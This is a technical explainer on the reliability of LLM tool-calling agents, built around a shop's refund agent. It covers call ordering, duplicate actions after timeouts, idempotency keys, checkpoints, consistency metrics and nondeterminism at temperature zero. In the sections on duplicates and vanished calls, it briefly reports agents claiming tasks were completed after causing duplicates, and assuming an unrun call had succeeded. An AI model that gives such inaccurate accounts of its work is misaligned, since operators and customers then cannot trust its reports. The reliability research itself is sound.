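The same principle could prevent the 40-cent refund, which would pass every check in the table because the amount is permitted. The shop could replace `create_refund` with a narrower tool that takes the identifiers of two charges. If both charges belonged to the same order, the tool would refund one of them in full, and otherwise it would return an error. The model would no longer choose an amount or a reason.

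## Calls in the wrong order, repeated calls and missing calls

If a refund tool takes two charge identifiers and works out the amount itself, the model can get little wrong in the arguments. The agent can still call the tool before checking for a bank dispute, call it twice, or never call it. Each call may be correct on its own, so a check that looks at one call at a time would miss these errors.

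### What has to come before what

An ordering requirement exists when one call has a precondition that an earlier call must establish. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) expresses this with sets. S is everything the agent has obtained so far, I(T) is what tool T needs as input, and O(T) is what T returns.

```
the agent can call T only if I(T) ⊆ S
after the call, S becomes S ∪ O(T)
```

The refund agent has to look up the charges, verify the case, issue the refund and notify the customer. Verification takes two calls, one for the order and one for disputes:

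```
                +--> check order -----+
list charges ---+                     +--> refund --> notify
                +--> check disputes --+
```

Five calls can come in 120 different orders, and only two of those respect every arrow. The damage from the others varies:

| Change of order | Result |
|---|---|
| Check disputes before the order | Harmless, because neither check uses the other's result |
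| Check the order before listing charges | The agent has no order number, so the call fails unless the model invents one |
| Notify before the refund | The email is false if the refund then fails |
| Refund before checking the order | A customer who placed two $40 orders may get one of them free |
| Refund before checking disputes | A customer who has already complained to the bank may receive the money twice |

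The model needs the list of charges before it can make a refund, because the call requires an identifier from that list. Missing data usually causes an error. Only the shop's rules require the two checks to come first. The schema of `create_refund` has no field for their results, so the payment service accepts the refund even if the agent skipped them. Tests can also miss a skipped or late check, because on a night without disputes, an agent that refunds first and checks later gets every refund right.

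Even the correct order leaves a small risk, because a customer can open a dispute between the check and the refund. That gap is longer when an agent checks the whole list before issuing any refunds than when it finishes each customer in turn.

### How often agents call tools too early

Qian and colleagues built travel-planning tasks in which each tool needs the output of an earlier one. The outputs are special identifiers, so a model can't skip a step by guessing. Ten models attempted 381 tasks of five steps each and made 1,142 invalid calls. In 1,093 of these (96%), the model called a tool before obtaining its inputs. The rest had a wrong tool name or wrong parameters. These are the results for six of the models:

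| Model | Calls made too early | Other invalid calls | Invalid share of all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 347 | 19 | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 318 | 1 | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 314 | 6 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 0 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | Below 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In one case, a model searched for places to visit and then skipped the first filtering step and went to the second, although its instructions gave the full sequence. The strongest models of 2025 had almost stopped making this mistake on short tasks. On eight-step tasks, 1.8% of GPT-5's calls were invalid.

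CostBench rejects a call that comes too early, so the agent learns of the error. The results therefore don't show how often a model skips a check that the next tool doesn't require, which is the more dangerous mistake for the refund agent.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested agents by disabling the first suitable function they tried and leaving another route to the answer. It recorded a "chaining failure" when an agent found one necessary tool but not the other, or used the tools out of order. Across five models that had to search 4,450 functions, chaining failures made up 7% to 14% of all failures. Most failures came from never finding the right function. When the prompt listed the functions, chaining failures made up 16% to 24% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's failures. Calls in the wrong order must account for a smaller share than these figures, since chaining failures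 also include missing tools. All five models are now old.

### How one refund becomes two

Suppose the shop charged a customer $80 in a single payment for a $40 order, so the agent has to refund half.

1. The agent calls `create_refund` with an amount of 4000.
2. The payment service sends the customer $40.
3. The reply takes too long, and the harness records a timeout.
4. The harness sends the request again, or the model does so after reading the error.
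5. The service sends another $40, because the two refunds together don't exceed the original payment.

The customer now has the goods without paying for them. Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026), by an engineer at Amazon Advertising, describes the same sequence and reports that repeated calls had taken up more of the engineer's time than any other kind of failure. A timeout shows only that the reply did not arrive in time, so the action may have succeeded.

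Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this uncertainty. The test used six simulated services, including payments, email and social media, and a hidden ledger that recorded every effect. Li then made requests fail in different ways. The table gives the share of runs in which six leading models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, caused a duplicate:

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
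|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| It took effect, but the server reported a fault | Error 500 | 8% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

Li caused these faults deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary use. Leading models coped well with a lost reply because they checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of those runs.

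Checking whether a call worked before repeating it doesn't prevent a duplicate if the first request is still pending. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 published a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the new one, and published it again. The original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, so the post appeared twice.

Li proves that no amount of checking can fully solve this problem. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time T when the network loses its first request. It must then resend the request by time T. Now suppose the first request is slow instead of lost. It takes effect after time δ, and a lookup shows that effect after a further delay λ. If δ > T + λ, the agent can't distinguish the slow request from a lost one until after it has resent it, so the action happens twice.

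Waiting before the lookup works if the operator knows the longest possible delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait produced exactly the intended effects in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait did so in only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Access to a lookup can even make duplicate actions more likely. The leading models duplicated 28% of actions that they could look up in an up-to-date list, compared with 13% of actions that they had no way to look up. Without a list, they usually asked a human operator, who may not be available when an agent runs unattended.

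Checks in the harness have similar limits. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) added a check before each retry and reduced duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task with frequent faults. However, their baseline agent was instructed to retry without checking, and they tested only one small model. When GPT-6 Sol was told that Li's harness would check before retrying, it asked for help less often, and its duplicates from slow requests rose from 50% to 71%.

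Automatic retries in the client software are worse, because they hide the timeout from the model. When Li added them, the share of runs with exactly the intended effects fell from 72% to 50%. An operator should therefore check whether the payment library retries by default.

The agent's report is unlikely to reveal a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with one, the agent reported the task as completed.

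### How idempotency keys work, and how they fail

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The harness attaches the same key to the first attempt and to every retry. Before acting, the service looks for the key in its records, and if it has already issued that refund, it returns the original answer. If a retry arrives before a slow first attempt, the retry takes effect and the first attempt does nothing.

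In Li's original set-up, only two of the 11 actions that needed keys accepted them. When Li extended keys to all of them, agents attached one in 98% of runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the key at first or changed it later:

| First attempt | Retry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Key A | Key A, same arguments | One refund |
| Key A | Key B, same arguments | Two refunds |
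| No key | Key A, same arguments | Two refunds |
| Key A | Key A, different arguments | One refund, then an error under Stripe's rules |

Slow requests were retried 432 times with the original key, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. Two retries used a new key, such as the original with `-retry1` added, and both caused duplicates.

The fourth row is fairly safe because the error stops the second payment. It becomes dangerous if the harness calculates the key from the arguments. Foojay recommends making the key from the step, the tool, a run identifier and a hash of the arguments (a short code computed from their exact text). If the model rewords an email before retrying it, the hash changes, the mail service treats the message as new, and the customer gets two emails. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also include the time, rounded to an interval, so a retry just after the interval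 ends would get a new key as well. The harness can avoid both problems by storing the original request with its key and resending both, instead of having the model write the call again.

A key can also be too general. Suppose the harness made the key only from the tool and the arguments, and a customer was due two separate $10 refunds on the same charge. The service would treat the second refund as a repeat and return the first one's result without paying the second $10.

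The service also has to reserve the key before it acts. Otherwise two copies that arrive together could both find the key unused.

### Calls that never ran

A call can disappear before it reaches the tool. In *When Your Agent's Tool Call Vanishes Mid-Stream*, Wu Long describes a bug report about the agent program OpenClaw, in which the connection broke while the model was still writing a call. The tool never ran, but the session didn't clearly fail. When the user later asked whether the job was done, the agent could assume it was, because its history contained the start of the call.

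Wu Long recommends treating a call without a result as failed. This is sensible when reporting to the user but risky as a rule for retries, because a call that timed out also has no result and may have taken effect. The harness can check whether it sent the request. If it didn't, the model can safely write the call again. If it did, the harness has to look up the outcome or resend the request with the same key.

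A batch of actions can stop halfway. One of Li's database tools inserts rows one at a time, so after a timeout the table may contain only the first half. The agent then has to read the table and send only the missing rows, because resending everything would duplicate the first half and giving up would lose the rest. Four models left duplicates in 25% of such runs, but in none when a key let the service resume the batch where it had stopped.

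The same problem arises when an agent restarts after a crash and finds half the night's refunds already paid. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on office tasks that began with partial, outdated or conflicting work. Success at resuming an interrupted job ranged from 17% to 90%, depending largely on whether the agent inspected the existing work first. The models avoided duplicating an existing item in 95% to 100% of tasks, but none replaced an incorrect item in more than about 17% of tasks. Many found the outdated item but didn't both remove it and create the correct one.

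### Parallel and asynchronous calls

A model can request several calls in one reply. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the harness may run these calls at the same time or in any order. If the model requests the dispute check and the refund together, it has requested the refund without seeing the result of the check, so the harness would have to hold the refund back even if it ran the check first. Developers can limit Claude to one call per reply with `disable_parallel_tool_use`. A less restrictive rule for the refund agent would allow the two checks to run in parallel but accept a refund only in a later reply.

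OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes an option that lets the model continue before a tool returns its result. The developer sets `async: true` on the tool, and the application still runs the job. When the job finishes, the application sends the result in a later request, with the original `call_id` to match it to its call.

OpenAI suggests using asynchronous calls to start slow lookups early while the model works on independent parts of a request. A dispute check may be slow, but the refund depends on its result. If the developer makes the check asynchronous, the model could issue the refund while the check is still running, and the interface would raise no error.

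Asynchronous results can also return in a different order from the calls. The `call_id` identifies each result, but the model must still identify which later steps the result affects. *AsyncTool* (2026) tested this with delayed results and found that weaker models often violated dependencies, neglected tasks and confused tools. *Async-RBench* (2026) compared nine agents that received results from helper agents either one by one or in batches. All nine completed fewer tasks when results came one by one. They responded worst to duplicate reports and to helpers that had failed. Prompting three of the agents to rebuild their plan after every result improved their response scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

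### State machines, checkpoints and compensating actions

A state machine is a set of stages with rules for moving between them. The harness can keep one for each customer, outside the model's control:

```
FOUND     -> CLEARED    when both checks pass
CLEARED   -> SENT       when the harness sends the refund
SENT      -> SENT       if no reply comes: retry, same key
SENT      -> REFUNDED   when the service confirms the refund
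REFUNDED  -> DONE       when the harness sends the email
```

The harness rejects a new refund unless the customer is in the `CLEARED` state. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) applies the same idea while the model is generating a call. Developers write rules about call order and state in a special-purpose language, and the system combines these rules with constrained decoding so that the model produces only calls that comply.

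A state machine needs results that software can interpret, and a misleading result can put it in the wrong state. If the agent searched for disputes with the wrong status label, the search would return an empty list and the state machine would still move the customer to `CLEARED`. The harness should therefore run the dispute check itself, with fixed arguments.

A checkpoint is a saved record of a run's progress that lets a restarted agent continue from that point. *Agent Reliability Starts With Idempotent Tools and Checkpoints* recommends saving the current step, attempted inputs, confirmed results, outstanding approvals, and the time or version of the data behind the plan. The conversation is a poor substitute, because an agent's message that it sent an email doesn't prove that the mail service accepted it.

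The harness has to save the request and its key before sending the refund. If it waits until the reply arrives to save them and crashes first, the checkpoint has no record of the refund, and the restarted agent may send another. If they were saved, the agent can safely resend the original request with the same key. If the tool supports neither keys nor lookups, the checkpoint shows only that the outcome is uncertain, and a person has to investigate.

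A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier step, for example by deleting a duplicate post. The tool has to return an identifier for whatever it created and offer a way to reverse the action. Many tools can't do this. Nobody can recall a sent email, and the refund agent can't cancel its own refunds. Even a successful reversal doesn't erase the mistake. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The reversal can also time out, so it needs its own key.

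| Remedy | What it does | What the tool must provide |
|---|---|---|
| State machine | Blocks calls whose preconditions are not met | Results that software can interpret |
| Idempotency key | Makes a retry safe | Support for keys, with records that outlast the retries |
| Checkpoint | Lets a restarted agent continue | A key or a reliable lookup for uncertain steps |
| Compensating action | Reverses a completed step | A reverse operation and an identifier |

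The refund agent can't rely on compensation, so the shop has to prevent the error. The simplest way to enforce the order is to put both checks inside the refund tool, which would pay only if both passed. The model could no longer skip the checks or run them too late, but the harness would still need a key and a checkpoint to prevent a second payment after a timeout or a crash.

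## Measuring whether an agent behaves the same way twice

A shop that forces its refund agent to make calls in the right order may still not know how much the rest of the agent's behavior varies from night to night. One good test run is weak evidence of consistency, since the next run on the same data might block an innocent customer's card. Researchers measure this variation by giving an agent the same task several times and comparing either its calls or its outcomes.

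### Comparing the calls

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measures tool-sequence similarity, which compares the names of the tools in the order the agent called them and ignores the arguments. For two runs, a and b:

```
similarity(a, b) = 1 - edits(a, b) / length of the longer run
```

Here `edits` is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of names into the other. The score for a task is the average over all pairs of runs, and a score of 1 means every run used the same sequence.

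Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the same formula and add a measure that ignores order and compares the share of calls that went to each tool in the two runs. The score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

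Suppose the refund agent normally lists the charges, checks the order, checks for disputes, issues the refund and notifies the customer. The table compares that run with three variations:

| Variation | Sequence similarity | Similarity of the mix of tools | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two checks | 0.60 | 1.00 | None |
| Skip the dispute check | 0.80 | 0.89 | The customer gets the money twice |
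| Issue the refund twice | 0.83 | 0.98 | The customer gets the money twice |

The harmless swap has the lowest sequence similarity because it takes two edits, while each dangerous variation takes one. The scores measure how much the agent's behaviour varied, which is a poor guide to how much the variation matters.

Argument consistency, Yagubyan's other measure, treats the arguments of a call as a set of key-value pairs:

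```
consistency = pairs found in both calls / pairs found in either call
```

If one run refunds `ch_102` with amount 4000 and reason `duplicate`, and another uses the same charge and reason but amount 40, the calls share two of four distinct pairs, for a score of 0.5. Two emails with the same recipient and subject but differently worded bodies also score 0.5. The wrong amount leaves the customer $39.60 short, whereas the rewording probably does no harm.

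Yagubyan matches calls by position, so the third call in one run is compared with the third in another. If one run skips a call, all its later calls are compared with the wrong ones, and argument consistency falls even if the agent's arguments were the same.

### Comparing the outcomes

Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and calculate p, the share of runs that succeed. The outcome consistency of the task is:

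```
outcome consistency = (2p - 1)^2
```

With five runs, an agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. The researchers' example of inconsistency is an airline's agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts and denies it in the other two.

An agent that always fails also scores 1, because p is 0 and (0 - 1)² = 1. The refund agent that pays 40 cents every night therefore has perfect outcome consistency. The researchers designed the score this way to separate consistency from ability, and because an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to debug and work around than one that fails unpredictably. But the score is of little use without the success rate. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, the least accurate of 15 agents succeeds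 16.7% of the time and has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

The study's preprint used a different formula, which scored a task 0 unless all its runs ended the same way. The researchers corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake, so outcome scores quoted from the preprint are not comparable with the current ones. The corrected formula still scores erratic agents too high when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs cannot split evenly, and its average score would be 0.2.

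A shop that wants the agent to succeed every time can use pass^k, the probability that it succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, pass^k equals p^k. An agent that handles 99% of nights correctly has a 74% chance of a month without a bad night and a 2.6% chance of a year without one. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of nights go wrong, the shop would need about 300 consecutive failure-free test runs.

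The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep one that passes the tests, but not an agent that issues refunds, because a failed attempt may already have moved money.

Researchers estimate pass^k from n recorded runs, of which c succeeded, by calculating what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

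```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. Only one of the 45 groups of eight runs contains only successes, so pass^8 is 2.2%. *AgentWorld* treats this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, but an agent with a true success rate of 80% would have a 17% chance of that. The formula is right on average but very noisy when k is close to n. With ten runs and k = 8, it gives 0 for seven successes, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. A reliable estimate therefore needs many more runs than k.

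An average success rate across a benchmark is not enough to calculate pass^k, because tasks differ in difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three-quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Its pass^3 is 13.4%, whereas an agent with a 35% chance on every task would have a pass^3 of 4.3%. Real agents show the same pattern. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 66.5% on single attempts to 47.5% on 20 in a row. If every task had been equally hard, it would have fallen to 0.03%.

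### Whether consistent agents are more often right

Yagubyan tested six models on 19 tasks, such as finding a free hour in a calendar or valuing a shop's stock. Each model attempted each task ten times, which produced 1,140 traces. The tools were simulated and always gave the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the model. The temperature, which controls how randomly the server picks tokens, was 1.0, the default for most providers.

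Sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The final messages to the user were word-for-word identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons.

| Model | Sequence similarity | Argument consistency | Different sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
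| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

Yagubyan then scored every run for correctness and compared combinations of model and task. In combinations with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the rest. Argument consistency had no significant correlation with correctness (0.12), and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

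Sequence similarity and correctness are linked partly because of how runs are scored. A run counts as correct only if the agent called every required tool, so an agent that sometimes skips one scores lower on both measures. The measures can still differ, since an agent that always skips the same required tool would have perfect similarity and no correct runs. The link comes from comparing groups of runs, so it doesn't show that the unusual run in a group is the one that fails.

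Vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", lowered sequence similarity from 0.89 to 0.79 and argument consistency from 0.72 to 0.52. Yagubyan therefore argues that clarifying a task improves consistency more than changing the model. This does not seem to hold for sequence similarity, where Llama 3.3 70B averaged about 0.19 below the mean of the other five models, nearly twice the drop from vague requests.

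When two runs differed, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests a monitor that compares an agent's first two calls with those of a reference run and flags any difference. However, even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so two steps often cover most of the run. The monitor would miss a double refund, and it would miss the refund agent's skipped dispute check, which should be the third call.

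All six models in the study are now old, and an unattended agent's runs could differ more than the study's did because real services return changing data. Yagubyan also excluded a seventh model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, because more than 15% of its tool-call responses were malformed. The averages therefore omit the model with the least reliable formatting and describe only the consistency of agents whose calls can mostly be read.

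*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) offers further evidence that disagreement between runs can signal a mistake. It tested agents built on Claude, GPT-5 and Llama models and used agreement between runs to predict failures. The accuracy of these predictions was 0.65 to 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for predictions based on the models' stated confidence. Checking for agreement can therefore give a useful warning, but it is too weak to be the only basis for approving a refund.

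### When different arguments matter

Wrong arguments can do damage, such as the false zeros that Li and colleagues found in *SilentProbe*. Yagubyan's finding seems to conflict with this, mainly because the tools and the scoring differed in what they accepted.

Many of the arguments in Yagubyan's tasks were search phrases, message texts and names. The simulated contact list ignored capitalization, so "Alice" and "alice" found the same person. The scoring was also lenient. For an email about a meeting, it checked the recipient and looked for "3pm" in the text, so the agent could word the rest as it liked. Tasks of this kind have many acceptable arguments, whereas a refund usually has one correct amount.

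The statistical evidence is also weaker than the word "benign" suggests. The correlation of 0.12 was not statistically significant, but with a sample of this size the true correlation could be about 0.3, which is about as strong as the 0.32 correlation between sequence similarity and correctness.

Averaging gives the amount of a refund the same weight as the wording of an email, although the amount matters more to the shop. An agent that sends the amount 40 every night also gets a perfect score, even if 40 is wrong. A more useful test would compare only the fields that determine what happens, such as the charge, the amount and the reason, and require them to match the known correct values exactly.

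### How much consistency has improved

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps.
- τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, including refunds and changed bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

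Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where possible. Reasoning models do not offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults. The overall reliability score combines consistency, how well an agent copes with faults and rewording, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. The study reports safety separately.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes it easier for agents to behave consistently, while GAIA's open web gives them more ways to go wrong. Agents also varied considerably in how many tokens and calls they used for the same task, especially on GAIA, so the cost of a run was hard to predict.

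Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a problem, which makes their approach vary more. Repeated failure may also contribute, because a weak model that always fails a task gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. But it cannot be the whole explanation, since the measures of the agent's actions do not depend on success. On the dashboard, two agents with accuracies of 28% and 44% have sequence similarities of 0.75 and 0.76, close to the highest score of 0.78.

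The number of tasks limits how precisely a benchmark can measure a model. Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an average success rate as:

```
variance = (B + W / N) / M
```

M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, B is the variance of the tasks' true success rates p, and W is the average of p(1 - p). Their example agent, with its 20% and 80% tasks, has B = 0.0675 and W = 0.16. If it attempted 26 tasks drawn at random from that mix, five times each, the standard error would be 6.2 percentage points. Unlimited runs would reduce that only to 5.1 points, so a small improvement on τ-bench is hard to detect without more tasks.

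### Whether agents keep to the same order

Rabanser and colleagues describe a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Across the 15 agents on the dashboard, average similarity is 0.84 for the mix of actions and 0.70 for their sequence. Yagubyan, by contrast, reports that agents reliably call the same tools in the same order.

The two conclusions differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. Yagubyan found that sequences were more stable than arguments, while Rabanser and colleagues found that they were less stable than the mix of actions, so the same sequence score could fit both descriptions.

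The scores also differ, at 0.87 and 0.70, although the formula is the same, probably because of the tasks. A job that takes two or three calls leaves little room for a different order, whereas an agent answering a GAIA question can search, open pages and run code in many sequences. Even in Yagubyan's study, Llama 3.3 70B's sequence similarity fell to 0.54 on vague requests. Temperature cannot explain the difference between the studies, because Yagubyan used the higher setting, which should have produced more variation.

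It is less clear how much of the variation on longer tasks comes from agents changing the order of their calls. An extra or missing call also lowers the sequence score more than the tool-mix score, as in the earlier examples of the skipped check and the double refund. Agents that kept the same order but sometimes repeated a search would therefore also produce a gap between the two scores. The dashboard's scores show that sequences vary, but separating reordered calls from added or omitted ones would require a different measure.

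For the refund agent, counting the runs in which the refund came before a required check is more useful than either kind of average. An agent could swap the order of its two checks every night and still be safe, while one with a sequence similarity of 0.99 could skip the dispute check on a night when it was needed.

### Newer models

In late November 2026, Princeton's dashboard still showed the same 15 agents, the newest of which used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Evidence on later models comes from other benchmarks, which measure consistency differently.

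*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave each model five attempts at each programming task in unfamiliar code and awarded partial credit. Scores on the same task had an average standard deviation of 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra and 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five attempts for 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 did so for nine. However, Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. A programmer who can check several attempts might therefore choose Opus 5.5, while GPT-6 Astra looks better for a job that gets one attempt and no review.

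Claude Fable 5.1's scores varied the most between runs of the same task, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Its total benchmark score was still the most stable of any model, because good runs on some tasks offset bad runs on others. A developer who gets the same total twice therefore learns little about whether the agent will handle a particular task the same way each time.

An agent can also be unstable on only a minority of tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents' results varied on between 18% (GPT-Sol) and 46% (Sonnet) of 50 repeated tasks. On a set of 87 tasks, Sonnet's score hardly changed on the typical task but changed greatly on about a quarter of them. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Operators can therefore use repeated tests to find which jobs need attention, even when the average looks steady.

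### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

Most variation comes from sampling. The model gives every possible next token a score, z, and the server turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature, T:

```
p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / sum of exp(z(j) / T) over all tokens j
```

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service agent choosing its next action. For simplicity, each action counts as one token:

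| Action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | -1.0 | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

In more than a third of runs at a temperature of 1, the agent does something other than look up the order. At a temperature of 0, the server picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should always produce the same output.

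In practice, an agent often doesn't behave the same way twice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

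The cause begins with rounding. Computers store numbers such as a model's scores with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) - 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds away the 0.1 when adding it to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ - 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

A server also processes requests from many users in batches, and its software divides up the sums differently depending on the batch size. The token scores for one request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one ranks first, and the model then generates every later token from different text.

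Thinking Machines Lab found that the same request can produce different results mainly because of what else is in its batch. An identical batch gives an identical result every time, so the order in which a graphics chip's many processors finish their work, which may be unpredictable and is often blamed, is not the main cause. A user can't control the rest of the batch, and fixing the random seed doesn't help because the variation does not come from random sampling. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that other researchers have observed the effect in code generation and in production systems.

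A single different token can change an agent's action. Hydari and Iqbal compare a database query for records whose status is `active` with one that also includes `pending`. The queries look alike, but the second returns more records, and the agent plans its next step from those results.

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed the fixed order could reduce the whole batch's output by 56%, and suggests that companies mostly reserve the method for debugging and verification because of this slowdown.

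Even if the refund agent always responded the same way to the same input, that would do little to make it safe. It gets new charges every night, and a different customer's name could change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. A service may also time out, or the provider may replace the model.

Repeatability is more useful after something has gone wrong. If the harness saved the model's full input and every tool result, a programmer can replay the failed run, change one thing at a time and see which change prevents the error. On an ordinary server, the same input can produce different outputs, so the error might disappear by chance and the programmer could wrongly conclude that the change fixed it.

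## What one bad call does to the rest of a long run

One bad call out of several hundred can cause a run to fail. An error rate that rarely causes a failure in a five-call test can spoil most runs of 500 calls. The effect would be easy to calculate if errors were independent, but agents repair some of their mistakes, and other mistakes make later calls worse.

### From one call to a whole run

The formula for repeated attempts at a task also applies to the calls within a run: if each succeeds independently with probability p, all n succeed with probability p^n. At 99% per call, a run of 100 calls is flawless 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the number of calls, H, at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s:

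```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

| Success per call | Calls until a flawless run is a 50% chance | Chance that 500 calls are flawless |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 69 | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 95% |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a short test, but it allows runs ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

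The formula treats every error as final. If e is the error rate and c is the share of errors that somebody or something catches and corrects, the calculation becomes:

```
chance of no silent error = (1 - e(1 - c))^n
```

Suppose the refund agent finds 125 customers with duplicate charges. Each customer requires four calls (two checks, a refund and an email), so the night takes about 500 calls. If 2% of calls go wrong and no errors are caught, the chance of a night without errors is about 1 in 24,000. If the harness catches and corrects 90% of the errors, 0.2% of calls still contain an undetected error, and the chance of a night without one is 37%. Catching 99% would raise that chance to 90%.

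Even at 37%, the average night has only one silent error, which might mean one wrong refund among 125. In a job that produces a single result, such as a set of accounts, the same error could make the whole result wrong.

### How often agents recover

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that agents correct about half of their errors without help. The study identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of agents using websites and desktop software, and the agents recovered from 725 of them, often within a few steps. In one trace, an agent looking for flights selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. The agent noticed the mistake on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

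The recovery rate was 55% in a collection of desktop tasks and 33% in a collection of web tasks. The two collections used different models, and the web traces had no screenshots, which may have made some recoveries harder to confirm. Duan and colleagues also found that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type and complete the task.

Correcting half of all errors is not enough for a long run. If the refund agent made errors in 2% of its calls and corrected half of them, more than 99% of 500-call nights would end with at least one uncorrected error.

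Many of the agents in this study could also see the result of each action on a screen. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a survival game, most eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after many attempts. They did worse when nothing signalled a problem, and in long runs they overlooked details and final steps. Asking a model to check itself does not reliably make up for a missing error message. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

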